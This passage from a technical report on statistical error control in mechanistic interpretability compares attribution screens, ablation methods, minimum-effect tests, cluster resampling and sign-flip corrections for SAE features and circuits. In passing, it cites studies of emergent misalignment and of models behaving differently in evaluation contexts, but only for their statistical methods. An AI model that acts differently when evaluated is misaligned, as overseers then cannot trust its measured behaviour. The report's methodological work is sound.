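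Guo and colleagues also compared gradients and probes on four models, each with a public SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included capital cities, antonyms, arithmetic and IOI. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure gradients and interventions, so luck in the first set couldn't inflate the results in the second. For each feature, they predicted the effect of zero ablation from the gradient and from a probe, and checked how often each prediction had the right sign:

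| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe figures look worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, while ablations that had no effect are left out. The probe read each feature only at the last position in the prompt, and many features were active only on earlier words. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features had a noticeable gradient estimate but a probe prediction of practically zero. Averaging over all positions mostly fixed this, but the probes still overstated the effects.

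Gradients also selected better features. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient estimate identified the candidate with the largest steering effect 16 times (steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations). The probe coefficient did so once, and FDFI, a measure of feature importance that allows for correlated features, did so three times. Guo and colleagues then ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. The sets selected by gradient had larger effects than those selected by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient on every task in every model. They also had larger effects on average than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues designed this last experiment after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the ablations in the table, which they planned in advance.

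The gradient estimates were nearly exact for weak steering and usually had the right sign when the steering was as large as the feature's maximum activity. At five times that size, most were off by more than half of the actual effect.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. They set to zero the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. They also checked how similar each ranking was when they calculated it from 8 texts and from 128. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

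| Ranking method | Perplexity after removal | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| Weight size × input size | 360,083 | 0.9998 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 0.965 |

The techniques behind relevance patching and EAP-IG did far better than the rankings based on size, even though their rankings were less stable. A shortlist can therefore stay the same on new data and still do poorly at identifying causes. This experiment removed a large share of the network at once and measured general language ability, so it is weaker evidence about finding the few features behind one behaviour.

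Researchers also shortlist attention heads by their attention patterns. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried this on four tasks in three models, and compared ablating the chosen heads with ablating ten random sets from the same layers. One screen for IOI chose heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name. In OLMoE, ablating the top five heads lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 for the random sets. In Pythia 1B, ablating the top five heads from the same screen raised accuracy by 7 points, which was within the normal range for random sets.

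Another task tested recall of which of two people lived in which city. Ablating the top five heads in Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%, so the screen had chosen heads that were lowering its accuracy. Ten random sets are too few for a formal test, because even a result more extreme than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% in the original IOI study, so the exact figures call for some caution.

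On this evidence, attribution patching or one of its successors is the best choice for shortlisting features by their effect on the output. Activity can still rule features out, because patching a feature changes nothing if it has the same value on the original and altered versions of every prompt. This can eliminate many SAE features, since most are inactive on any given word.

### Why an attribution screen doesn't fit ScreenMin

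ScreenMin relies on a false candidate usually reaching the shortlist on one link's p-value and being tested on the other's, which is independent of the first. An attribution score and a patching test don't separate the links in this way, because both measure the whole path from input to output. On prompt j, the patching effect d_j is the attribution estimate g_j plus an error:

d_j = g_j + e_j.

Suppose a feature has no effect on average, but the sample happens to include many prompts on which d_j is positive. If the errors are small, g_j will be positive on most of those prompts too. The same chance excess then puts the feature on the shortlist and gives it a small p-value. This dependence between the shortlist and the p-values is stronger when the screen is more accurate.

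The following calculation is a derivation rather than a published result. Suppose none of an SAE's 24,576 features has an average effect. A researcher shortlists the 100 whose average attributions are furthest from zero in standard errors, patches them on the same prompts, and corrects only for those 100, with a threshold of 0.0005. If the two averages for each feature are jointly normal, the expected number of false findings depends on the correlation between them:

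| Correlation | Expected false findings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 |

The relevant correlation is between the chance errors in a null feature's two averages. Correlations across components, such as those Jafari and colleagues report, don't measure it. But Guo and colleagues computed gradients and ablations on the same prompts and found that their signs agreed more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the correlation between errors could be high. A researcher who screens with gradients should therefore patch on new prompts or keep the Bonferroni threshold for all 24,576 features.

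Comparing features' activity and then ablating them fits ScreenMin better, because each step tests one link. But a feature's two p-values can still be related if they come from the same prompts. Ablation removes more when a feature is more active, so if a feature happens to be very active on the original prompts, both its response to the input and its ablation effect may be overestimated. Comparing activity on one set of prompts and ablating on another makes each feature's two p-values independent, although different features can still depend on one another.

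Using the average gradient takes less compute than ablating every feature, but it is a poor test of the second link. The output is usually somewhat sensitive to a push along any feature's direction, even if that feature is never active on the task. With enough prompts, nearly every feature would seem to affect the output and pass the screen. ScreenMin would then have little advantage over Bonferroni, because its extra power comes from discarding features that lack both links.

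## What counts as a false positive inside a deterministic network?

A language model with fixed weights gives the same logits whenever it receives the same prompt, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Ablating a feature on that prompt also has the same effect every time. If a researcher cares only about 300 particular prompts and ablates the feature on all of them, they have measured the average change directly, and there is no sampling error for a p-value to account for. A false positive is possible only if the researcher draws a conclusion about more than those prompts.

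### Where the randomness comes from

The randomness usually comes from the choice of prompts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), methods for finding circuits (the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour) implicitly assume that each component has an importance score for a whole population of prompts. Researchers estimate that score from the prompts they happen to draw. For the IOI task, the population is every sentence that the templates and the lists of names, places and objects can produce. A false positive is a feature whose average effect over all those sentences is zero, but whose average effect in the sample is far enough from zero to pass the test.

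The error guarantee covers only that population. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish variation due to drawing new prompts of the same kind from variation due to rephrasing them, and find that different templates tend to activate different circuits. A small p-value from IOI's 15 templates is therefore weak evidence about other ways of saying that one person gave something to another.

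Some interventions add randomness. Resample ablation, for example, replaces a feature's value with its value on a randomly drawn prompt. Training is also random, which matters if the claim is about a kind of model rather than one particular copy. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, and three failed to converge. For a claim about models trained this way, the sample size is the number of trained copies, however many prompts are run through each one.

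### Almost every active feature has some effect

The tests so far have mostly used the null hypothesis that a feature's average effect is exactly zero. But a model's output depends on thousands of interacting numbers, and nothing in training forces that average to be zero for an unimportant one. Oskin measured how much each neuron and attention channel contributed directly to the logit of the predicted word in 18 models. Counted by absolute size, between 3,000 and 200,000 components contributed to a single prediction. Most of these contributions cancelled out, and counting against the net total reduced the number to dozens. Direct contributions aren't the same as ablation effects, but they suggest that small effects are widespread.

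Epidemiologists have a similar worry. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) allows that everything may have some small causal effect on everything else, and asks the researcher to set a threshold for a meaningful effect.

With enough prompts, a test of exactly zero will detect even a negligible effect. Suppose that patching a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. From GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on IOI, that changes the odds for the right name from about 35.2 to 1 to about 34.8 to 1. If the sample average equals the true effect, the results are:

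| Prompts | Standard errors from zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 15.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |

With about 9,000 prompts, the feature passes the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 tests. The effect is real, so this isn't a statistical error, but few researchers would call the feature a cause of the behaviour. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) notes that a p-value mixes effect size with sample size.

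SAE features that never fire on the task are an exception, because their effect is exactly zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs with 425,984 features across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. On any one example, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these features (3% to 7%) had different values on the original and altered prompts.

This means there are few false positives for familywise error control to prevent. A feature that never changes has a patching effect of zero on every prompt, so no test will reject its null hypothesis. A feature that does change probably has some average effect, in which case rejecting its null is correct. A researcher could therefore report thousands of features with trivial effects without breaking the guarantee.

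The test still gives some information about direction. If a feature's true effect is positive, a two-sided test at the Bonferroni threshold has at most a 0.05/(2 × 24,576) chance of finding a significant negative effect. By Boole's inequality, the probability of getting even one sign wrong across all 24,576 features is at most 2.5%. But knowing the sign doesn't help much if the effect is too small to matter.

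### Testing for a minimum effect

The most direct remedy is to change the null hypothesis from "the average effect is zero" to "the average effect is no larger than δ in either direction", where δ is the smallest effect worth reporting. To test this minimum-effect null, the researcher subtracts δ from the absolute value of the sample average, divides the result by the standard error, and looks up the one-sided p-value.

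With δ = 0.1, the feature in the table no longer counts as a finding, and adding prompts makes its p-value larger. A feature with a true effect of 0.15 and the same standard deviation can still pass, but it needs about 340 prompts for a 50% chance of passing at the Bonferroni threshold, compared with about 40 in a test against an effect of exactly zero. A feature with a true effect of 0.11 needs about 8,500.

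Choosing δ is harder. The best basis is an outside standard, such as the smallest change that would alter the model's answers in practice. *The Quantification of Replicability* had no such standard for the effect of a genetic variant on a gene's activity, so it used 10% of the estimated baseline. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting the models that score a language model's answers during training, also uses 10%. When a patch pushes a component outside its usual range, the library labels the patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in output.

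On IOI, 10% of the average logit difference is about 0.36, and losing that much reduces the odds for the right name from 35:1 to about 25:1. This threshold may be reasonable for attention heads but too strict for SAE features. If 50 features each contributed 2% of the behaviour, none of them would qualify. The researcher should fix δ before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards is another way of choosing which features pass.

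A significant result from a test of exactly zero doesn't show that an effect exceeds δ, even if the sample was large enough to detect an effect of that size. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) distinguishes the minimum detectable effect, which researchers use to plan a sample size, from tests of whether an effect is large enough to matter. It also describes equivalence tests, which reverse the null hypothesis and can show that an effect is smaller than δ. By combining these with tests of whether an effect exceeds δ, a researcher can sort features into important, negligible and undecided.

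Minimum-effect p-values also work with the adaptive version of ScreenMin. Neither ScreenMin nor AdaFilter was published with this use in mind, but the proof for the adaptive threshold carries over. Suppose one of a feature's two links is no larger than its δ. Its p-value is at most c with probability at most c, so if the two p-values are independent,

P(both p-values ≤ c) ≤ c × P(the other p-value ≤ c) ≤ c × P(the smaller p-value ≤ c).

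The proof requires this bound. Each link needs its own δ, because one link's effect is a change in the feature and the other's is a change in the output. The minimum effects also restore some of ScreenMin's advantage over Bonferroni, because they keep most features with only trivial links off the shortlist.

### Comparing a component with random ones

Researchers can avoid choosing δ by asking whether a component matters more than randomly chosen ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed tests of this kind for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), defining a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They examined six circuits. Two belonged to small models whose weights a compiler generated from a program, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, including the IOI circuit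 and one for completing a range of years, both in GPT-2 small.

Three of their tests check whether a circuit is ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the model's score should be statistically independent of its normal score.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should be unnecessary.

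The minimality test measures the average absolute change in score when the researcher removes a connection. This average is zero only if the connection has no effect on any prompt, so zero would be a poor standard. Shi and colleagues instead add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections, and record the change. They call a connection in the original circuit unnecessary if they can reject the hypothesis that removing it changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

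The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the two in GPT-2 small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the other GPT-2 small circuit, with little effect on how closely either matched the full model. A circuit passes these tests when they don't reject the null hypothesis, so low power makes it more likely to pass. The researchers didn't measure how often the tests miss a flawed circuit.

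Two other, more flexible tests compare the whole circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random connections could also come from the circuit itself.

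These two tests hold the prompts fixed and draw circuits at random, so their p-values are about a population of circuits. The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. If a circuit beats all 100 random circuits, the p-value for the claim that it beats more than 90% of the population is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Applying the same test to 24,576 features with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 125 random comparisons for each feature.

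Comparing a feature with random components ranks its effect but doesn't show whether that effect is important. In any SAE with 24,576 features, about 2,458 have larger effects than 90% of the others, and with enough data all of these would pass the comparison, even if none of their effects is worth reporting.

Random components can also be too weak a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with random sets of the same size and composition. Ablating a circuit found with EAP-IG lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But ablating a circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits' components had a larger effect than random ones because they were important for nearly every task. Components from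 another task's circuit would therefore be a better comparison for a claim about one behaviour.

The SAE also needs a random baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Intervening on an SAE feature can therefore have a real effect even if training the SAE didn't find anything special about the feature's direction.

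### Comparing the model with an untrained one

Méloux and colleagues propose a different comparison, in which the researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

They tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model. For each layer, they averaged the activations over a film review and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 20 random copies of the network. The random copies still passed on some information about the words in the review, which the probe could use. For predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

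With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to outperform every copy to be significant, even without a correction for testing several layers. The failure to find a difference is therefore only weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing useful about sentiment, and the later layers showed a growing advantage. A Bonferroni correction for 24,576 features would require at least 491,519 random copies.

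A researcher needs only 19 random copies if they compare each feature with the highest-scoring feature in each copy. However, this limits the chance of any false finding to 5% only if the trained network as a whole behaves like a random one. It doesn't protect against naming the wrong features in a network that has learned the task.

For patching, an untrained network is also too weak a baseline. It can't do the IOI task, so patching its features would have little systematic effect on the logit difference, and many unimportant features in a trained model would have larger effects. Méloux and colleagues themselves call eliminating findings that also appear in random networks "a very low bar".

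They still see a deeper problem, which they call non-identifiability: several explanations can fit the same network. The average effect of a specified intervention on a specified model is identifiable, and more prompts improve the estimate. Whether the feature is where the mechanism is located may not be identifiable. If two parallel paths can each produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one path can explain it as well as a circuit with only the other. Both circuits could pass a valid test, and neither result would be a false positive.

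### The null depends on the intervention

The claim "this feature has no effect" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what replaces the feature's value. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 on every prompt, and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit difference. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 2. Mean ablation and resample ablation both replace 4 with 4 and change nothing. The null hypothesis of no effect is therefore false for zero ablation and exactly true for the other two.

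A linear approximation, which is a derivation rather than a published result, shows when they disagree. Let a be the feature's value on a prompt and g the change in logit difference per unit of the feature. The average effects are:

- zero ablation: −E[g] × E[a] − Cov(g, a)
- mean or resample ablation: −Cov(g, a)

As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both the average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two are the same if the feature's average value is zero. Mean and resample ablation can still differ if the model's output doesn't respond linearly to the feature.

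Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), compared several interventions on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the IOI task. They argue that replacing a component's value deletes information the model needs and can also insert false or inconsistent information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They also tested counterfactual ablation, activation patching from a version of the prompt with different names.

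| Intervention | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation. No constant replacement carries information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the remaining 89% to spoofing. A significance test that used optimal ablation would have to fit the constant on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another, because a constant fitted to the test prompts would understate the damage.

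More recent results suggest that how much zero and mean ablation disagree depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods caused. The drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of seven model families, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. As the formula would predict, units' average activations were close to zero in the five families with high correlations, but often far from zero in GPT-2. The choice of method therefore matters most in GPT-2, which researchers have used for many of their standard examples.

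The interventions tend to agree better when they target a whole set of important components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems lowered performance by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons.

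Whether a component counts as a false positive depends on the question asked as well as the model. When Oskin replaced the components that seemed to carry a prediction, the prediction changed 81% of the time with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same 33% of the time with zeros, but only 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeroing the rest of the model also removed the many components that push against the predicted word, which made the selected ones look more sufficient than they were.

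Even activation patching can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple geometry. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states all lie within 5 units of zero. The states (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5) are both natural, but copying the second neuron's value from the second state into the first produces (4.5, 4.5), which is 6.4 units from zero, so it isn't a natural state. The resulting change in output is real, but the model may never respond that way to ordinary prompts.

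A researcher should therefore choose the intervention in advance and name it in the claim. To claim that a feature matters under all three of zero, mean and resample ablation, the researcher can use the intersection-union test, which takes the largest of the three p-values. If a significant result under any one of them would count as a finding, the family for one SAE grows to 73,728 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷.

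## Does the guarantee hold when features and prompts depend on one another?

ScreenMin's guarantee assumes that all the p-values are independent. In a language model, a feature's two p-values can be related because both come from the same prompts. Different features can be related because they respond to the same things, and prompts can be related because they share words. Any of these three kinds of dependence could break ScreenMin's guarantee. Only dependence between prompts could break the guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm, because both methods allow the p-values to be related in any way.

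### A feature's two p-values

A feature's two p-values are independent if they come from correct regression models, but not if the activity comparison and the ablation use the same prompts. In the second case, when one p-value is small enough to put the feature on the shortlist, the other tends to be small too.

A rough calculation made for this report suggests how much dependence between a feature's two test statistics matters. Suppose none of an SAE's 24,576 features has either link, and a researcher uses one-sided tests and the adaptive version of ScreenMin. The expected number of false findings is about 0.025 if the two statistics are independent, about 1.4 if they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and about 35 if they are identical.

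Using separate prompts for the two tests prevents this and adds little computation.

### Features that overlap

SAE features often overlap. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, the ten features most strongly associated with failure had nearly equal effect sizes, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, and all ten barely activated on the prompts the model got right. Several of them may have been responding to the same phrase, "the keys". A feature can also split. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image encoder, allows for one SAE feature to correspond to several in another SAE trained from a different random seed.

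ScreenMin's proof needs independence between features because each feature's testing threshold, α/|S|, depends on how many others pass the screen. If a null feature tends to have small p-values when few others pass, its threshold tends to be lenient when its p-value is small, which makes a false rejection more likely. Djordjilović and colleagues found no excess errors in simulations with positively correlated features, but they have no theorem for this case and call it an open question.

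Using separate prompts for the two links gives a partial answer. The following bound is also a derivation. Suppose one set of prompts supplies every feature's first p-value and an independent set supplies every second p-value. Take the features whose second link is absent, and hold all the first p-values fixed:

1. The adaptive procedure stops at a threshold t for which at most α/t features have either p-value at or below t. So at most α/t features have a first p-value that small.
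2. Let t₁ be the largest threshold that meets this weaker condition, which involves only the first p-values. The procedure's own threshold can't be higher than t₁.
3. At most α/t₁ features have a first p-value at or below t₁. If the second link is absent, the second p-value is also that small with probability at most t₁.
4. The expected number of false findings among these features is therefore at most (α/t₁) × t₁ = α.

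The same argument, with the links exchanged, covers the features that lack only the first link. The total is at most 2α, so running the procedure at α/2 keeps the FWER at or below α however the features depend on one another. This makes the test moderately stricter. If 1% of 24,576 features have one very strong link and the rest have none, the threshold falls from about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is still 49 times the Bonferroni threshold.

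### Prompts that share words

Every method described so far requires each p-value to be valid on its own, and the usual tests give valid p-values only if the prompts are independent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi built their 300 prompts from four templates, eight objects, eight locations and 29 names. If the claim covers only sentences that can be generated from these templates and words, the prompts are independent draws and the usual tests are valid. But a researcher generalizing to sentences with other objects has a sample of eight objects, however many prompts contain them.

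Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the average number of prompts in a cluster (here, prompts with the same object) and ρ is the correlation between results from the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With 300 prompts and eight objects, k is 37.5. If no feature has an average effect, and a researcher ignores the clusters, a normal approximation gives these results:

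| Correlation within an object | Equivalent independent prompts | True error rate of a 5% test | Expected false findings after Bonferroni, 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 9% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 36% | about 680 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 66% | about 6,900 |

Bonferroni takes the p-values as given, so it can't correct errors in them. Even a correlation of 0.01 breaks the guarantee, because small errors in the standard error matter most at very strict thresholds.

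The "cryptographic keys" feature is an extreme case because almost all of its variation is between objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treated the prompts as independent and got a Holm-adjusted p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. If the object is the unit of analysis instead, the evidence is that the feature was active on one of eight objects and the model failed most often on that object, a match that would occur by chance with probability 1/8.

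Dependence can also be severe in real datasets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers into one cluster. Treating every row of one of its datasets as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

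### Resampling whole clusters

Miller's correction adds the products of deviations for every pair of results in the same cluster. If those results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays the same. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

A researcher can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws eight objects with replacement from the original eight, takes all the prompts for each one, and recalculates the average effect. Repeating this thousands of times gives a set of averages whose spread estimates the standard error. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples templates first and then items within each chosen template, because its prompts share both templates and items.

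These methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level have true error rates of 8% to 12%. *Copying Before Suppression* had only three or four template groups in each setting, so it also reports intervals that ignore the templates. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, and one p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. The paper attributes the rise to unstable standard errors in a few resamples and keeps the original p-value as its main result. With so few items, neither p-value is very reliable.

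When there are very few clusters, a researcher can limit the claim to the clusters tested. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tests 24 IOI prompts from eight templates, treats those templates as the complete set of interest, and reports no population p-values.

It is usually better to write more templates and use more objects than to add prompts that reuse the same ones. With eight objects and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts that share an object, even an unlimited number of prompts gives only as much information as 80 independent ones. At the same correlation, 300 prompts spread over 100 objects give as much information as 250 independent ones.

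Shared words also undermine the use of separate prompts for screening and testing. If both sets contain "the keys", a quirk of that phrase can put a feature on the shortlist and then make it pass the test. Each object should therefore appear in only one of the two sets, and so should each template if the claim extends to new templates.

### Flipping signs to gain power

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between features, so it is too strict when many features overlap. The maximum-statistic method (Westfall and Young, 1993) measures the dependence from the data. It works with any test that can generate artificial null data, which is simplest to do for patching effects by flipping their signs. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes both the maximum-statistic method and sign-flipping. Let d_ij be the change in logit difference from patching feature i on prompt j.

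1. For each feature, divide the average of d_ij by its standard error and ignore the sign. Call the result T_i.
2. Choose +1 or −1 at random for each prompt, and multiply every feature's result on that prompt by the same sign.
3. Recalculate every T_i and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 maxima, and add the maximum from the original data.
5. Let q be the 95th percentile of these 1,000 maxima, and reject the null for every feature whose original T_i is above q.
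6. Remove the rejected features, recalculate q from the rest, and continue until there are no new rejections.

If a feature has no effect, and its results are symmetric around zero, the original signs are no more likely than any other pattern. The largest T_i among the null features therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of the values it takes when the signs are flipped. The threshold q comes from a set that includes all the null features, so it is at least that high, and so the probability of any false finding is at most 5%.

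Using the same signs for every feature preserves the correlations between features. Exact copies of a feature always get the same test statistic, so adding copies doesn't raise the maximum. If an SAE's 24,576 features consisted of 1,000 independent groups of copies, the threshold would be about 4.06 standard errors, compared with Bonferroni's 4.75, and the researcher would need about 23% fewer prompts for the same power. In Hemerik's example, which tests 4,088 bacterial genes for an association with vitamin production, Holm's method rejects 53 hypotheses and the maximum-statistic method, using permutations instead of sign flips, rejects 74.

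The flips need no extra model runs because they reuse the recorded patching results, but they require independent prompts. If prompts share objects, the researcher should average each feature's results within each object and flip the sign of the whole object. With eight objects there are 128 distinct patterns (reversing all the signs leaves T_i unchanged), so the smallest possible p-value is 1/128. Bonferroni would need at least 20 objects before any of 24,576 features could pass. The maximum-statistic method needs only six, though its power would still be very low with so few.

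The symmetry assumption is stronger than assuming an average effect of zero. Suppose a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on 90% of prompts and raises it by 0.9 on the other 10%. Its average effect is zero, but a sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none where the feature raises the logit difference. All 20 results are then negative, and a sign-flip test of the average gives a p-value of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold. The problem shrinks as the sample grows, but SAE features that fire on only a few prompts are likely to have skewed effects.

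*GLOW* (2026), which applies the method to images, warns that choosing regions to fit the real data and then reusing them on the permuted data biases the comparison in favour of the real data. For the same reason, a researcher who screens and tests features on the same prompts would have to repeat the screen after every flip, which requires patching results for the features that the original screen discarded. Testing the selected features on new prompts avoids this.

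A researcher also cannot apply the flips to the larger of a feature's two p-values, because flipping removes both links, while the union null is also true when only one link is absent. For a single feature with two independent tests, the flips would put the 5% cut-off where each absent link has a 22% chance of passing, because 0.22² is about 0.05. A feature with one very strong link and one absent link would then pass 22% of the time.

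### When every entangled feature is significant

Even a valid correction for dependence can produce a list of features that is hard to interpret. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, used SAEs to find out what a treatment changes in a randomised trial. They converted images of the subjects into SAE features and tested whether each feature differed between the treated and control groups. A feature that mainly represents something else may still respond slightly to what the treatment changes. Mencattini and colleagues prove that as the sample or the treatment effect grows, the probability of rejecting the null for every such feature approaches 1, even with a Bonferroni correction. These rejections are correct, since the treatment changes all of those features, but they may reflect only one underlying effect.

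Mencattini and colleagues' method, Neural Effect Search, takes the significant feature with the largest effect, adjusts the remaining features for it, and tests them again with a new Bonferroni correction. It repeats this until no remaining feature is significant. In simulated trials using photographs of faces, with two real effects, ordinary tests found both effects as power increased but also flagged more and more entangled features. Neural Effect Search largely avoided this. When the researchers gave each method the true number of effects, the ordinary methods typically found the stronger one and then chose a feature entangled with it instead of the weaker one.

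They also used the method on 44 videos of ants, where it picked two of 4,608 features. One matched grooming, a behaviour that earlier studies had found the treatment affected. The other matched a coloured mark in the background that happened to be more common in one group. They left out the Bonferroni correction because the sample was small, so this result has no familywise guarantee. The method's theorem holds only for large samples and assumes that the SAE separates the effects almost completely.

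These tests cover only the link from treatment to feature, so they can't identify mediators in a language model. Adjusting for other features could also hide some mediators. If the input changes feature A, and A changes feature B in a later layer, B may no longer appear to respond to the input after adjustment for A, even though B carries the effect to the output.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

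Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested how much a search for causes depends on the prompts. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and must predict D. They drew three independent sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, which removes connections between components if doing so barely changes the output.

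The circuits differed a great deal, even between draws from the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three draws. Across the five models, 1% to 2% of the connections that seemed specific to one band appeared in all three. Yet a circuit from one draw was about as accurate on another draw's prompts as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Adding band-specific connections to a shared core helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from.

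Each extraction used about 1,000 sequences, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. ACDC removes connections one after another, and the effect of removing one depends on which it has already removed. A slight difference between prompts can therefore change which connections remain. Testing each feature separately in the intact model avoids this dependence on order. ACDC doesn't calculate p-values, so its instability doesn't show that a familywise guarantee has failed.

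In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that a smaller, universal core lacked. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections selected in most runs, though a high selection frequency doesn't limit the probability of a false finding.

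## Which tests with error guarantees have been run on model features, and what did they find?

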